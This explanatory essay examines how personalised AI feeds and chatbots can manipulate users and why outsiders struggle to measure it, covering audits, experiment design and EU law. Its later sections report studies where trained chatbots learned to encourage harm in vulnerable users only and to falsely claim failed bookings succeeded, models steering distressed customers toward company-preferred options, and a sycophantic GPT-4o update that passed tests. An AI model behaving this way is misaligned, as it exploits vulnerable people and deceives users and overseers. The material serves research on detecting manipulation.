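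In 2024 Jennifer Allen, Duncan Watts and David Rand estimated how much posts on Facebook had reduced Americans' willingness to be vaccinated against Covid-19. Unflagged posts that raised doubts about vaccines had about 46 times the total effect of posts that fact-checkers had flagged as misinformation, mostly because far more people saw them. One unflagged post was a newspaper's accurate headline about a healthy doctor who died two weeks after his vaccination. Readers could easily conclude that the vaccine had killed him, though the headline didn't claim this. The exact figure depends on the model used to combine survey experiments with records of what people saw.

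### Pleasant and agreeable content

People look for a cause when something bothers them. They can keep watching compulsively after they stop enjoying it, but Maria still enjoys many of her videos, so she has no particular reason to ask why she keeps watching. People are also less likely to question views they share. In the 2023 writing experiment, they were a third as likely to notice the assistant's bias when it matched their own opinion.

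The largest body of evidence on this comes from Anthropic. In *Who's in Charge?*, Sharma, McCain and colleagues (2026) analysed 1.5 million Claude.ai conversations from one week in December 2025. To protect privacy, they had AI models read and summarise the conversations. A small model discarded clearly irrelevant conversations, such as purely technical ones. A larger model, Claude Opus 4.5, then rated how far each remaining conversation could distort the user's beliefs, value judgements or actions. It also checked for signs that such distortion had occurred, such as the user expressing regret.

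| What the AI could distort | Example | Severe potential | Signs that it happened |
|---|---|---|---|
| Beliefs | Confirms that the user is the target of a plot | 0.076% of conversations | 0.048% |
| Value judgements | Declares a partner toxic and says to leave | Lower, but above 0.01% | None found |
| Actions | Writes private messages that the user sends unchanged | Lower, but above 0.01% | 0.018% |

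These rates are low, but 0.076 per cent of 100 million conversations a day would be 76,000. About 8 per cent of conversations about relationships and lifestyle had at least moderate potential for distortion, compared with less than 1 per cent of those about software.

Claude rarely made things up. It mostly confirmed what users already suspected, or gave confident answers to questions nobody could answer, such as what an ex-partner was thinking. Users often asked for this confirmation and then built on it. In a separate set of more than 500,000 conversations rated by users, those with moderate or severe potential for distortion got a thumbs up more often than average. People who rate conversations may not be typical, and they had no alternative reply to compare with the one they got. But if this kind of influence were obvious and unpleasant, the ratings should have been lower.

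A commenter on *Disempowerment patterns in real-world AI usage*, a summary of the study, objected that errors alone could produce such low rates. This is a serious problem because if the model wrongly marked one harmless conversation in 2,000 as severe, those errors would account for two-thirds of the 0.076 per cent. Sharma and colleagues report that over 95 per cent of the model's ratings were within one level of a human's, but that measure counts "moderate" and "severe" as agreement. They also warn against treating the rates as precise. The count of actual harm could also be too low, since many people who regret following a chatbot's advice never go back to tell it.

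### When the changed person approves

The same study describes about 50 cases in which users came to believe in things like coordinated surveillance or a secret romance. Most still held the belief at the end of the conversation, and some broke off relationships or sent confrontational messages because of it. In about 50 other cases, users sent partners, exes or relatives messages that Claude had written. Many regretted it immediately, and one summary includes the words "It wasn't me."

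The difference probably comes from what happened next. Someone who sends a badly judged message gets a reply, and she still has her old standards to judge the message by. Someone who believes in a conspiracy can use the belief to explain away whatever seems to contradict it, and the belief also changes the standards she would use to evaluate it. Maria's case is more like that of the conspiracy believer. If someone showed her how much she had changed since January, she might say that she used to be naive.

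A person's approval of her new tastes is weak evidence that the influence behind them was benign. Almost any successful influence, including education and friendship, will produce that approval, whether the new taste is for string quartets or for outrage.

The philosopher John Christman suggested in 1991 that whether a desire is a person's own depends on how it developed. Roughly, it is hers if she didn't resist the process that produced it, or wouldn't have resisted had she paid attention to it. Good teaching and friendship usually pass this test. A student who finds out why her teacher chose certain books will normally still value what she learned from them, although a student whose school hid every rival view may feel cheated. If Maria learned that she saw eleven break-ins in one week because she had paused on one, she might feel tricked, but she might also say that the break-ins were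 real and she was right to worry.

Teaching and friendship differ from the feed in other ways. A good teacher gives students skills they can use to argue against her. You can talk a friend out of something, and the friend sometimes changes as much as you do. Parents can read a textbook, but nobody else sees Maria's videos. These differences aren't absolute, since parents shape small children who can't consent, and friends influence each other without noticing.

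Christman's test also has a weakness here, because Maria would be applying it after the feed had changed her. If the feed has also made her less bothered by how she came to hold her opinions, she will approve of the process as well. Some changes can be checked without relying on her judgement. Her estimate of burglary, for example, can be compared with police figures and found to be too high. There is no such check on whether she was right to give up choir in order to feel safer.

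Sharma and colleagues similarly don't count a change in behaviour, or deference to an AI, as harmful in itself. Someone who relies on satellite navigation and forgets how to steer by the stars has lost a skill, but she still gets where she wants to go.

### Writing it down first

In January Maria could have written down what she wanted from the year and how worried she was about crime. Those notes might have helped her notice later changes. In Williams-Ceci's second experiment, the researchers had recorded people's opinions weeks before the writing task, which let them detect a change that most people didn't attribute to the assistant. Naaman now writes down his own thoughts before he asks an AI for help, so that he knows the first idea was his.

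A record can show that Maria changed, but not why. The researchers could attribute the shift they saw to the assistant because people who wrote without it hadn't shifted, but Maria can't compare herself with how she would have been after a year without a feed. She would also have to guess in January which opinions to record, and she might not have thought to include choir. Even if she recorded the right ones, her views may have changed so much by November that she reads the note and decides it was wrong.

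### Comparing notes

Other people may not be able to help Maria, because they may miss the same things she does. A covert experiment on Reddit suggests that even a large group of argumentative people can miss an influence campaign aimed at them.

From November 2024 to March 2025, University of Zurich researchers used dozens of accounts to post AI-generated comments on r/ChangeMyView, a forum where people post an opinion and invite others to argue against it (Willison, 2025, *Unauthorized Experiment on CMV Involving AI-generated Comments*). A second AI guessed users' age, race, gender, location and politics from their old posts, so that the comments could appeal to them (404 Media, *Reddit Issuing Formal Legal Demands Against Researchers Who Conducted Secret AI Experiment*). The moderators found out when the researchers emailed them (eWeek, *University Ran Secret AI Tests on Users*).

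The experiment had serious ethical faults. The users never agreed to take part, and the forum bans AI-generated comments. Retraction Watch's *Experiment using AI-generated posts on Reddit draws fire for ethics concerns* (2025) lists some of the accounts' false identities, including a rape victim, a trauma counsellor and a Black man opposed to Black Lives Matter. The researchers said they had checked every comment for harm and the subject was important enough to justify breaking the rules. The university's ethics commission gave the lead researcher a formal warning but at first defended publication, arguing that the risks were minimal. The researchers then decided not to publish (Engadget's *Researchers secretly experimented on Reddit users with AI-generated comments* (2025)).

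The researchers' draft claimed that the AI's comments were three to six times as persuasive as human ones, according to Vice's *AI Chatbots Just Ran a Mind-Control Experiment on Reddit*. They measured persuasiveness by "deltas", which users award to comments that change their view. Linch puts the AI at the 98th percentile of users. Both figures come from unpublished work, and users may award deltas for clever arguments that don't change their minds for long.

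The experiment is more informative about detection. These users knew that somebody was trying to change their minds, because they had invited people to try. They didn't know that the commenter was software with an invented life story and a profile of them. Each comment looked ordinary, and the pattern was visible only across many accounts. Some users may have been suspicious, but no complaint from them exposed the experiment.

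Comparing feeds would be even harder, because if Maria's neighbour mostly gets videos about football, neither of them can tell whether the other's feed is strange or just suits a different person. People who knew Maria before are more likely to notice a change, because they can compare her with how she used to be. But she now sees two of them, her friends from choir, less often.

### Taking a break

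If Maria went a few weeks without the feed, she would learn whether she misses it and what she does with the time. The break would be a poorer test of whether the feed had changed her opinions, because it is least likely to reveal the changes that last longest. If 95 per cent of a shift in opinion remains after each day, a month's break would remove nearly 80 per cent of it, but if 99.4 per cent remains, the break would remove only about 17 per cent.

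In the experiment on X, switching the algorithm off didn't reverse people's opinions either. People in Kirk's chatbot trial felt sad to say goodbye to the chatbot. If Maria felt low in her first week without the videos, she could take that as proof that they were good for her.

### Asking a second AI

Maria could have another AI review her feed, since it could watch everything she watched without getting tired or frightened. In Anthropic's study, an AI sorted a huge number of conversations and mostly came close to human ratings, although its first filter missed about one in ten of the conversations that mattered.

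A reviewer that judged one video at a time would miss the problem, because each video is accurate and harmless on its own. To catch it, the reviewer would have to compare the whole feed with something outside it, such as local crime figures or what Maria said she wanted in January.

She would also have to trust the AI reviewer, which can influence her as easily as the feed can. If its developer trained it on users' approval, it might learn to reassure her. Sharma and colleagues tested a preference model, which is used to score replies during training. Anthropic had trained this one to favour helpful, honest and harmless replies. They used it to pick the best of up to 32 replies to each of 360 prompts that invited Claude to take over the user's judgement. The replies it picked did so about as often as replies picked at random. So ordinary safety training doesn't automatically produce a model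 that protects well against this kind of influence.

Maria could reduce the need for trust by asking only for things she can check. "You saw 41 videos about burglary this month and 3 in January, and the police recorded fewer burglaries than last year" is more useful to her than "your feed is manipulating you". A simple program could count the videos. But if she turns the feed off whenever the count is high, the feed loses watch time and could learn to frighten her with videos of fires and car accidents, which the program doesn't count.

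## Why outside observers may be unable to measure it

To prove that Maria's feed is manipulating people, an outside researcher has to show that people changed, that the feed caused the change, and that it did so by manipulation. A survey might show that people in Maria's town became more afraid of burglary, but not why. An experiment might show that the feed frightened them, but that wouldn't prove manipulation, because accurate reporting of a crime wave would frighten them too.

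### The missing counterfactual

The feed's effect on Maria is the difference between what she believes in November and what she would have believed then without it. Nobody can observe that counterfactual, because she watched the videos.

Records of Maria's behaviour don't show how much of it the feed caused. *Estimating the Causal Impact of Recommendation Systems from Observational Data* (2015) gives the example of people who look for winter gloves on Amazon, see a hat among the recommendations and click on it. Earlier analyses counted such clicks and credited recommendations with roughly 10 to 30 per cent of a site's activity. But some of those shoppers would have searched for a hat anyway. Similarly, a record of 400 burglary videos that the feed chose for Maria doesn't show how many she would have searched for anyway.

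Comparing Maria in November with Maria in January doesn't isolate the feed's effect either, because people's tastes drift anyway. In the 2022 simulation by Carroll and colleagues, users' preferences drifted even when the feed was random, and in the opposite direction from where the trained systems pushed them. If Maria's fear of crime would have fallen by 5 points without the feed and rose by 10 with it, the feed's effect is 15 points, but a before-and-after comparison shows only 10. If her fear would have risen by 10 points anyway, perhaps because a neighbour was burgled, the feed had no effect, but the comparison still shows 10.

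It is also unclear what "without the feed" should mean. In their 2023 paper, Carroll and colleagues list random recommendations, posts in chronological order, a competitor's recommender and no platform at all as possible comparisons. The same feed could look harmless compared with a competitor's but harmful compared with what a person would do without the platform, such as singing in a choir.

The standard solution is to assign people to the feed at random and use the average outcome of those who don't get it to estimate what would have happened to the others without it. This measures an average effect, so even a perfect experiment on thousands of people couldn't prove that the feed changed Maria in particular.

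### How many people would an experiment need?

Researchers usually want an 80 per cent chance of detecting a real effect (the study's power) and accept a 5 per cent chance of reporting one that doesn't exist. With two groups, or arms, of equal size, the number of people needed in each is about

$$n \approx \frac{2\,(1.96 + 0.84)^2}{d^2} \approx \frac{15.7}{d^2}$$

where $d$ is the effect in standard deviations. An effect of 0.5 is fairly large, enough to take someone from the middle of the population to about the 69th percentile. If the auditor knows whom the feed affects, she needs about 63 of them in each arm.

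Suppose the feed has this effect on 2 per cent of users and none on the rest, and nobody knows which users are affected. (This is a realistic worry, since in an experiment covered in the next section a chatbot learned to exploit simulated users when only 2 per cent of them were vulnerable.) The average effect is then 0.01, and an experiment needs about 157,000 people in each arm to detect it. The experiment on X and the six-month experiment by Stray and colleagues each had fewer than 10,000 participants in total.

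The formula assumes that people's answers are independent, that everyone uses their assigned feed and finishes the study, and that the feed moves all the affected users equally and in the same direction. Real studies don't meet all these assumptions. In Gauthier and colleagues' study of X, about 85 per cent of participants said they had kept to their assigned feed most or all of the time. If 15 per cent of people in the large study got none of the effect, each arm would need about 217,000 people.

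Whether the feed moves everyone in the same direction matters even more, and a feed that only maximises engagement has no reason to do so. If it made half of the affected users more afraid of crime and the other half less afraid by the same amount, the average effect would be zero however many people took part. The auditor could instead check whether opinions had become more spread out, but with 2 per cent of users affected, that would take about 1.3 million people in each arm.

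Guessing who is vulnerable makes the problem much easier.

| Share of the tested group that the feed affects | People needed in each arm |
|---|---|
| 2% (users in general) | 157,000 |
| 10% | 6,300 |
| 20% | 1,570 |
| 50% | 250 |
| 100% | 63 |

If lonely people who watch late at night made up 5 per cent of users but half of those affected, one in five of them would be affected, and the auditor would need 1,570 in each arm. To find them, she might have to give about 63,000 people a short questionnaire, which is still far less work than following 314,000 people for months. But her study would miss the other half of the affected users. If she guessed wrong and the vulnerable people were new parents, she might find nothing and wrongly reassure everybody. The feed has an advantage because it can learn who is susceptible from every user's behaviour.

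Measuring opinions before people start using the feed also helps. If people's earlier and later answers have a correlation of 0.8, the auditor can use the earlier ones to remove much of the ordinary variation between people, which reduces the 157,000 to about 57,000. That is still more than most universities could recruit. For Meta, with 3.5 billion daily users, even the original 314,000 would be about one user in 11,000.

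### Neighbours and private feeds

An experiment also needs a comparison group that the feed doesn't influence. If Maria tells a neighbour about the break-ins she has seen in her feed, the neighbour becomes more afraid too, and the difference between them shrinks. If people without the feed pick up half its effect this way, the study measures only the other half and needs four times as many participants to detect it as reliably.

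One remedy is to give the feed to some whole towns and not to others. But people in the same town tend to resemble each other, so each additional participant from a town adds less information. The sample has to grow by a factor of $1 + (m-1)\rho$, where $m$ is the number of participants per town and $\rho$ measures how alike they are. With 1,000 participants per town and a $\rho$ of only 0.01, the factor is about 11, so a sample of 157,000 participants would have to grow to 1.7 million.

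Generated feeds are even harder to study. When a recommender shows Maria a video, an auditor can usually find the same video and watch it. A video made only for Maria might exist nowhere else, and unless the company keeps a copy, nobody can examine it later. Carroll and colleagues cite a similar argument by the legal scholar Lauren Willis, that companies targeting advertisements at a particular person at a particular moment may produce too many versions to monitor, or to recover when a court asks for them. Courts also commonly ask how a reasonable person would have understood an advertisement, and that test doesn't suit an advertisement designed for a single person's weaknesses.

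### Test accounts

Researchers who can't run experiments on a platform's users can create test accounts and have software operate them as if they belonged to ordinary people. *Rabble-Rousers in the New King's Court* (2025) points out that such accounts show how an algorithm behaves without the complication of real users' habits.

In one of the larger recent audits, *Algorithmic Audit of Personalisation Drift in Polarising Topics on TikTok*, Pecher, Tuna and colleagues (2026) ran 68 American accounts in September 2025 and January 2026. Most accounts first searched for and watched 25 videos on a divisive topic, then spent up to an hour a day on TikTok's main feed for 15 days. The researchers used OpenAI's GPT-4.1 to predict, from each video's description and audio transcript, whether the account's imaginary owner would be interested. If so, the account watched the whole video, liked it and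 bookmarked it. Otherwise it moved on after a second or two. The accounts came across more than 80,000 different videos.

In one part of the audit, 32 accounts started with a single divisive topic but also watched any cooking videos that appeared. The eight accounts that started with American politics received 5,117 videos on that topic, while the eight that started with the flat-earth theory received 735 on theirs. The figures were 126 for vaccination and 6 for climate change. Cooking gradually took over the feeds for the other three topics, so TikTok's algorithm didn't lead every account deeper into its starting topic. Popularity doesn't fully explain the difference, because hashtags about vaccines and American politics were both very popular.

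Four other accounts watched left-leaning and right-leaning political videos equally. Their feeds were mostly left-leaning and became slightly more so over nine days. Earlier audits had found that TikTok favoured right-leaning content. Pecher and colleagues suggest that events in the United States at the time may partly explain their result, so it might not hold a few months later.

Test accounts work well for checking a specific rule. For example, European law prohibits platforms from showing minors advertisements based on profiling. In *The DSA's Blind Spot*, Solarova, Jakubcik and colleagues (2026) created three pairs of TikTok accounts with the same interests, one posing as a minor and the other as an adult. In ten days they collected 7,095 videos, 1,346 of them with some form of advertising. They found no sign that TikTok profiled minors for the advertisements it sold itself. But the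 law's definition of advertising leaves out posts that a brand makes or pays an influencer to make, and these closely matched the minors' interests. The match was five to eight times stronger than for the formal advertisements shown to adults. Three pairs is a small sample, but the audit shows where the rule may have a gap.

Automated test accounts may not behave enough like people. In a pilot for *Auditing Algorithmic Personalization in TikTok Comment Sections* (2026), accounts that passively watched partisan videos didn't get noticeably more political recommendations of the same kind. TikTok may give little weight to passive watching, or it may treat new automated accounts differently. An account that likes and bookmarks every relevant video doesn't behave like Maria, who never likes or searches for anything.

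A test account also has no opinions to change. Its script fixes its tastes, so it can show how a feed responds to those tastes but not whether the feed would change a real person's. It might even make a manipulative feed look harmless. If posts that provoke outrage never make the account more interested in such posts, a system that learns from responses may stop showing them to the account while still showing them to people they influence.

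### Bots that copy real people

In *Causally estimating the effect of YouTube's recommender system using counterfactual bots* (2023), Hosseinmardi, Ghasemian and colleagues dealt with part of the counterfactual problem by copying real viewing histories. They took 125 histories, many heavy in far-right videos, from a panel of 87,988 Americans who had agreed to let a research company track their desktop browsing.

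For each history, four bots watched the same 60 videos, so that YouTube had the same information about all of them. One bot then watched the next 60 videos that the real person had watched. The others followed simple rules: always choose the top recommendation beside the current video, choose one at random from that list, or choose one at random from the homepage. The researchers estimated the person's own preference as

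$$\hat{y}^{\text{pref}} = y^{\text{expr}} - y^{\text{alg}}$$

where $y^{\text{expr}}$ is how partisan the real person's videos were and $y^{\text{alg}}$ is the same measure for a bot that followed recommendations.

On average, the bots that followed recommendations watched less partisan videos than the real people did, and the gap was largest for people who watched the most partisan content. The team also had bots switch from far-right to moderate videos. Within about 30 videos, far-right content had almost disappeared from the recommendations beside each video, though it lingered on the homepage. Hosseinmardi and colleagues conclude that popular claims that YouTube manipulates its users are overstated.

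This is good evidence against the claim that YouTube's recommendations were pushing people to extremes at the time. It doesn't cover YouTube before 2019, when the company changed its algorithm, or viewing on phones. The bots also compressed months of viewing into two or three days.

A limitation that matters more for Maria is that the method counts whatever a person watched beyond the recommendations as preference, regardless of where that preference came from. If researchers had copied Maria's history to a bot in November and had it follow the feed, the bot might have watched fewer burglary videos than she did. They would then have concluded that the feed was moderating her interest in burglary, even if the feed had created that interest over the year. To detect that, they would have needed to follow her, and people like her without the feed, from the beginning.

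### Donated data

People can also give researchers their own records, by downloading their data from a platform or installing a browser extension that saves what they see. This is the only outside method that shows what real people's feeds contained, and with a generated feed it may be the only way to get the videos.

But few people donate their data, and those who do may be unusual. In the experiment on X, Gauthier and colleagues offered participants extra money to run an extension that saved the first 100 posts in each type of feed. Of the 6,043 people who completed the first survey, 784 ran it, and 599 ran it at the end. People who are embarrassed by how much they watch, or convinced that someone is spying on them, may be the people whose data an auditor most needs, but they are probably less likely to take part.

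Users with rare viewing habits are hard to find even in a large panel. Of the 24,871 viewing histories that Hosseinmardi and colleagues sampled, only 17 came from the group that watched the most far-right content. That panel also recorded what people watched but not what YouTube offered them. A browser extension can record both, but it can't show what the same person would have watched or believed without the feed.

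### Holdout groups

A company can withhold a system or feature from a randomly chosen group of users, called a holdout group, and compare them with everyone else for months or years. Of all the methods, this comes closest to showing how people would have behaved without the system or feature, and a large platform has enough users to detect very small effects.

A company can also separate a change in people from a change in what they see. In 2015, Henning Hohnhold, Deirdre O'Brien and Diane Tang of Google described experiments in which groups of users saw different search advertisements for a long period, then all saw the same ones. Any remaining difference in how often the groups clicked had to come from what people had learned while the advertisements differed. A company could similarly give two groups different video feeds for a year, then the same feed for a week, and see whether one group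 watched more videos about crime that week.

The experiment on X suggests, however, that switching an algorithm off may not undo its effects. When the study began, 76 per cent of participants were already using the algorithmic feed. If a company created its holdout group by switching off the feed for people who had used it for years, it would probably find no difference and might conclude that the feed had never influenced anyone. The group should therefore consist of new users.

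People in a holdout group may also leave the platform because they find it dull, and those who stay are then no longer comparable with users outside the group. The company would therefore have to survey the people who left too. It would need a survey anyway to measure beliefs, because its records only cover behaviour on the platform.

The main obstacle for outsiders is that the company decides whether to run the experiment, what to measure and whether to publish. Carroll and colleagues point out that evidence of manipulation would damage the company's reputation, so it has little reason to let anyone look for it.

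### Testing the feed instead of the people

Cen and Shah (2020), in *Regulating algorithmic filtering on social media*, propose a test that uses invented users instead of real ones. It applies to rules of the form "the feed should be similar for these two users", such as a rule that articles about Covid-19 shouldn't depend on the reader's politics. To check that rule, the auditor gives the algorithm two invented users who differ only in their politics and compares the feeds.

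The test treats each feed as $m$ items drawn from a distribution with $r$ unknown parameters $\theta$, such as the share of items about burglary. The auditor estimates these from both feeds and calls the difference between the estimates $\Delta$. The platform fails if

$$\frac{m}{2}\,\Delta^{\top} I\,\Delta \;\geq\; c$$

The left side grows with the number of items and with the distance between the estimates. It gives more weight to differences that can be estimated precisely from the items, as measured by the Fisher information $I$. The cut-off $c$ comes from a standard chi-squared table and depends on $r$ and on the highest false-alarm rate the auditor will accept.

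Suppose the two invented users differ only in whether they have paused on burglary videos, and each gets 180 videos in one evening. With a false-alarm rate of 5 per cent, the platform fails if the test statistic is above 3.8. If burglary makes up 20 per cent of one feed and 10 per cent of the other, the statistic is 5.6 and the platform fails. If the shares are 15 and 10 per cent, the statistic is only 1.8 and the platform passes. But if that smaller gap lasted ten evenings, the platform would fail, because ten times as many videos would raise the statistic to about 18.

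Cen and Shah prove that if an algorithm passes the audit, then with enough items nobody could reliably tell from people's decisions which of the two feeds they had seen. This holds for any person and any decision, because the difference between the two invented users can affect a decision only through the feed. The auditor therefore doesn't need data on people's decisions, such as how they voted.

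Passing the audit guarantees only that the two feeds have similar effects, so a feed that frightened both users equally would pass. The auditor also needs a way to run the platform's algorithm on invented users, as well as a good description of each item. A test that only counted burglary videos would miss the difference if both users saw the same number but one saw them just before bedtime. Personalised feeds are supposed to differ between users, so somebody also has to decide which differences to prohibit.

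A later proposal, *A User-Driven Framework for Regulating and Auditing Social Media* (Cen, Mądry and Shah, 2023), avoids some of this by comparing each user's feed with a baseline. The suggested baseline is what the person would see without filtering, such as every post from the accounts they follow in chronological order, and the platform's feed would have to contain similar information. This could work for X, but Maria's feed has no unfiltered version, because the videos don't exist until the AI makes them.

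### Who can get the data

Outsiders have lost some of their access to platform data. According to Boutopoulou's *Why the UK Needs Better Social Media Data Access* (2026), X ended free access for academic researchers in 2023, and Meta closed CrowdTangle, a widely used tool for tracking posts, in 2024. Researchers can also no longer use YouTube's programming interface to trace chains of recommendations, as earlier audits did.

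In the European Union, Article 40 of the Digital Services Act gives researchers studying risks to society two ways to get data from platforms and search engines with more than 45 million monthly users there. They can ask a company directly for public data, such as posts and likes, but they must apply to a national regulator for internal data. *Vetted Researcher Data Access*, published by the Irish media regulator Coimisiún na Meán, sets out the conditions for getting internal data. Among other things, applicants must belong to a research organisation, be independent of commercial interests, keep the data secure, show that they need it and publish their results free of charge. Coimisiún na Meán makes the final decision on applications for internal data from every large platform established in Ireland.

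The internal data could be very useful for studying manipulation. Alliancy's *DSA, EHDS* reports that it includes what individual users saw and the results of companies' own tests of their algorithms. These results might show that a company knew a change to its feed made people more anxious and kept the change because they watched for longer. That would be better evidence of manipulation than anything a test account could collect.

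The system is still new. Regulators began assessing the first applications on 29 October 2025, according to Medienrat (2025), the media regulator for Belgium's German-speaking community. By 19 May 2026 they had received 49 applications and were still assessing them, according to the European Commission's *Commission holds roundtable on data access for vetted researchers* (2026). By then the Commission had enforced the separate duty to provide public data by fining X and accepting commitments from AliExpress.

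Researchers also have to know what to ask for, and platforms must publish catalogues of their internal data to help them. But the platforms supply the data themselves, so a researcher can't easily tell whether it is complete. At a meeting in Paris in November, a Commission official acknowledged that researchers will have to check it against other sources. Alliancy lists advertising registers and court documents among the options. Large platforms also publish yearly risk assessments and independent audits, but Scott and Jahangir (2026) point out in *5 Things to Know About the Digital Services Act 2026 Risk Reports* that these don't establish whether the companies are keeping users safe.

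This may not cover Maria's feed. In August 2026 the Commission designated ChatGPT as a very large search engine because it can search the web to answer questions. ChatGPT has until the end of December to meet the additional duties (Erkul Dayanc, 2026, *EU subjects ChatGPT, Reddit, Roblox to stricter oversight under Digital Services Act*). Reddit and Roblox count as platforms because their users share content with the public. The law has no separate category for very large AI services (Bruns, 2026, *Making Meaningful Use of the EU's Digital Services Act*). A service that makes each video for one person and doesn't search the web might therefore be neither a platform nor a search engine, however many users it had.

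Even with full access, researchers could only study what had already happened. If the company had never kept a holdout group or asked users about their beliefs, researchers would have no such data to request.

### What the AI Act requires a regulator to prove

The EU's AI Act bans some kinds of manipulation outright. Article 5(1)(a), which has applied since February 2025, covers a system only if it meets all of these conditions:

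- Technique: the system uses subliminal techniques that people can't consciously perceive, or purposefully manipulative or deceptive ones.
- Distortion: the aim or the effect is to distort someone's behaviour materially, by appreciably impairing their ability to make an informed decision, so that they take a decision they would not otherwise have taken.
- Harm: this causes significant harm to that person or to others, or is reasonably likely to.

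*The EU's AI Act needs to address critical manipulation methods*, a commentary on an earlier draft, objected that the draft covered only subliminal techniques, which don't seem to influence people much. The final text is broader. The commentary also argued that the law should count lost time and lost autonomy as harms, but the final article mentions neither. The recital explaining the article emphasises serious harm to health or finances, including harm that builds up over time.

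Maria's case would be difficult on every condition. Her videos are true and she can see them, so a regulator would have to argue that the way the feed selected them was purposefully manipulative. She can defend her vote with correct figures, so it would be hard to argue that she couldn't make an informed decision. The phrase "would not otherwise have taken" raises the counterfactual problem, because the regulator would have to show what she would have done without the feed. Voting for a different council candidate is not obviously a significant harm to anyone, though giving up choir and losing touch with friends might be if it damaged her health.

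Some of the ban's conditions are easier to meet. A regulator doesn't have to prove that the company wanted to distort anyone's behaviour, because the effect is enough. The article also covers groups of people, so experiments that measure only average effects could count as evidence. Under the Commission's non-binding guidelines of February 2025, a system can break the rule even if nobody intended it to manipulate, for instance because it learned manipulative tactics in training. Under the same guidelines, personalised advertising isn't manipulative in itself.

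Companies that break the ban face fines of up to €35 million or 7 per cent of worldwide turnover, whichever is higher, so they will probably contest each condition. Intent may matter even where the law doesn't require it. Carroll and colleagues report that American courts treat it as important evidence in cases about deceptive trading, although most of the relevant laws don't require it. If a system learned its tactics by trial and error, there may be no record, such as an email, of anyone proposing them.

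The European Commission has an easier task in its Digital Services Act case against TikTok's addictive design. A platform can break that law by failing to assess and reduce a risk, so the Commission doesn't have to prove what any particular user would have done without the feed.

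## Testing the system, and the limits of its human overseers

The company that makes Maria's feed can run tests that no outsider can. It can try the system on thousands of simulated users before real people use it, read any reasoning the system writes down, inspect its internal calculations, and delay the release if something looks wrong. These tests can protect Maria only if they include simulated users like her and the system's overseers, the people responsible for judging, correcting or stopping it, act on the results.

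### Two vulnerable users in a hundred

In *On Targeted Manipulation and Deception When Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback*, Williams, Carroll and colleagues (2024) trained chatbots to win the approval of simulated users. They started with Llama-3-8B-Instruct, a small model that Meta had already trained to behave safely. Other language models played the users and rated the chatbot's replies. After each round, the researchers trained the chatbot on the highest- and lowest-rated conversations, then let it talk to more simulated users.

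In one setting, users told the chatbot that they felt tempted by something harmful, such as drugs or violence, and rated it highly if it encouraged them. In another, the chatbot tried to book a trip for the user with a tool that always failed, and the user couldn't see the failure. Before training, the chatbot behaved well in nearly all of these conversations. Within a few rounds of training, it was encouraging drug use and claiming that failed bookings had gone through.

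Most real people would not thank a chatbot for encouraging them to take drugs, so the researchers made most of the simulated users prefer sound advice and only a small share reward encouragement. Even when only 2 per cent of users rewarded it, the chatbot learned to recognise them from their background information and encouraged only them. It could do this even when the information didn't mention that they were gullible.

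Training favours this because it earns slightly more reward. If each satisfied user gives a reward of 1 and each dissatisfied user gives 0, sound advice for everyone earns an average of 0.98 per conversation, and encouragement for everyone earns 0.02. Encouraging only the vulnerable users and giving the rest sound advice earns 1. Training produced this behaviour even though it gains only 0.02 over sound advice for everyone.

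Standard tests were little help in detecting the change. The researchers tested the trained chatbots on existing benchmarks for toxic language and sycophancy (telling people what they want to hear). Scores often barely moved, even for chatbots trained entirely on vulnerable users. When only 2 per cent of users were vulnerable, the scores were the same as before training. Unlike the experiments in the previous section, these benchmarks wouldn't improve with more questions, because none of the questions come from the kind of person the chatbot had learned to exploit.

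Williams and colleagues tried two remedies. Adding ordinary safety data, up to three-quarters of all the training data, did little to reduce the harmful behaviour. But it improved the benchmark scores, so a developer might have thought the problem was solved. They also used GPT-4o-mini to remove conversations it classified as harmful before the chatbot could learn from them. This often helped. In the booking task, however, the chatbot stopped lying about bookings and instead avoided bad ratings more subtly, by talking users out of booking. For instance, it asked whether they really wanted to visit New York in such weather.

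The researchers designed the simulated users to reward bad behaviour, so the experiment doesn't measure how many real people would. The largest model they tried had 27 billion parameters, which is small by current standards. Conversations lasted one or two exchanges. When the researchers tried up to ten, training became unstable and the chatbots didn't become noticeably more harmful. The experiment is good evidence that chatbots can learn through training to find a small group of exploitable people, but it doesn't test a months-long influence campaign.

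### Do other models do this?

In the nearest later replication, *Moloch's Bargain*, El and Zou (2025) trained two small models to write sales pitches, election messages and social media posts that a simulated audience would prefer. They then used GPT-4o to look for harmful content, which became more common in 18 of 20 comparisons even though they had told the models to stay truthful. For example, the share of one model's social media posts that contained false information rose from 1.7 to 4.8 per cent. In the two exceptions, the other model's posts became more accurate. Real people also chose the trained model's sales pitches in 56 per cent of 925 comparisons. But every member of the audience saw the same messages, so the experiment doesn't test whether the models would target anyone.

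Jiang, Li and colleagues (2026) did test targeting in *The Customer Never Sees the Goal*, on 15 models, including recent commercial ones. In one of their 540 scenarios, an airline customer who is short of money asks whether to take a $420 refund or a $150 voucher. Without other instructions, the model recommended the refund all 20 times. When the airline secretly told it to promote the voucher, it recommended the voucher and gave the customer's lack of money as the reason.

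To measure targeting, the researchers compared pairs of customers whose messages differed only in one sentence, such as one about whether money was tight. Twelve of the 15 models used a customer's distress or money worries to promote the option the company wanted. When the company's goal was openly stated, the nine open models promoted that option more often to vulnerable customers than to the others, by 7 percentage points for distress and 10 for money worries. For the newest Gemini model, the differences were about 20 points. GPT-6.1-sol hardly ever promoted the company's option, so developers can apparently train a model to resist such instructions.

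These models got their goal from a written instruction, whereas the chatbots trained by Williams and colleagues learned theirs from users' ratings, so the two findings only partly support each other. Commercial models can recognise and use a vulnerability when given a reason to, but nobody has published evidence that a company's own training has taught a model to pick out a vulnerable minority.

### How the GPT-4o update passed its tests

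In April 2025 OpenAI released an update that made GPT-4o flatter people, validate their doubts, fuel their anger and encourage impulsive actions. OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) explains how the update got through the company's checks. One change added a reward based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. Each change had looked beneficial on its own, but OpenAI believes that together they weakened the main reward, which had been limiting sycophancy. In its first statement, quoted on its forum in *Sycophancy in GPT-4o* (2025), OpenAI admitted that it had "focused too much on short-term feedback".

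Before the release, OpenAI ran the model on fixed sets of prompts, and the results generally looked good. It also gave the update to a small number of users, who seemed to like it. Some expert testers reported that the model's behaviour felt slightly off, though none named sycophancy as the problem. OpenAI had discussed the risk of sycophancy for some time, but none of its required pre-release tests measured it. The company decided to trust the positive results over the testers' impressions.

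The user trial was a poor check because it measured almost the same thing as the new reward. If a company trains a model to please people and then tests whether people are pleased, a good result only confirms that the training worked. Maria's feed would also do well in such a trial.

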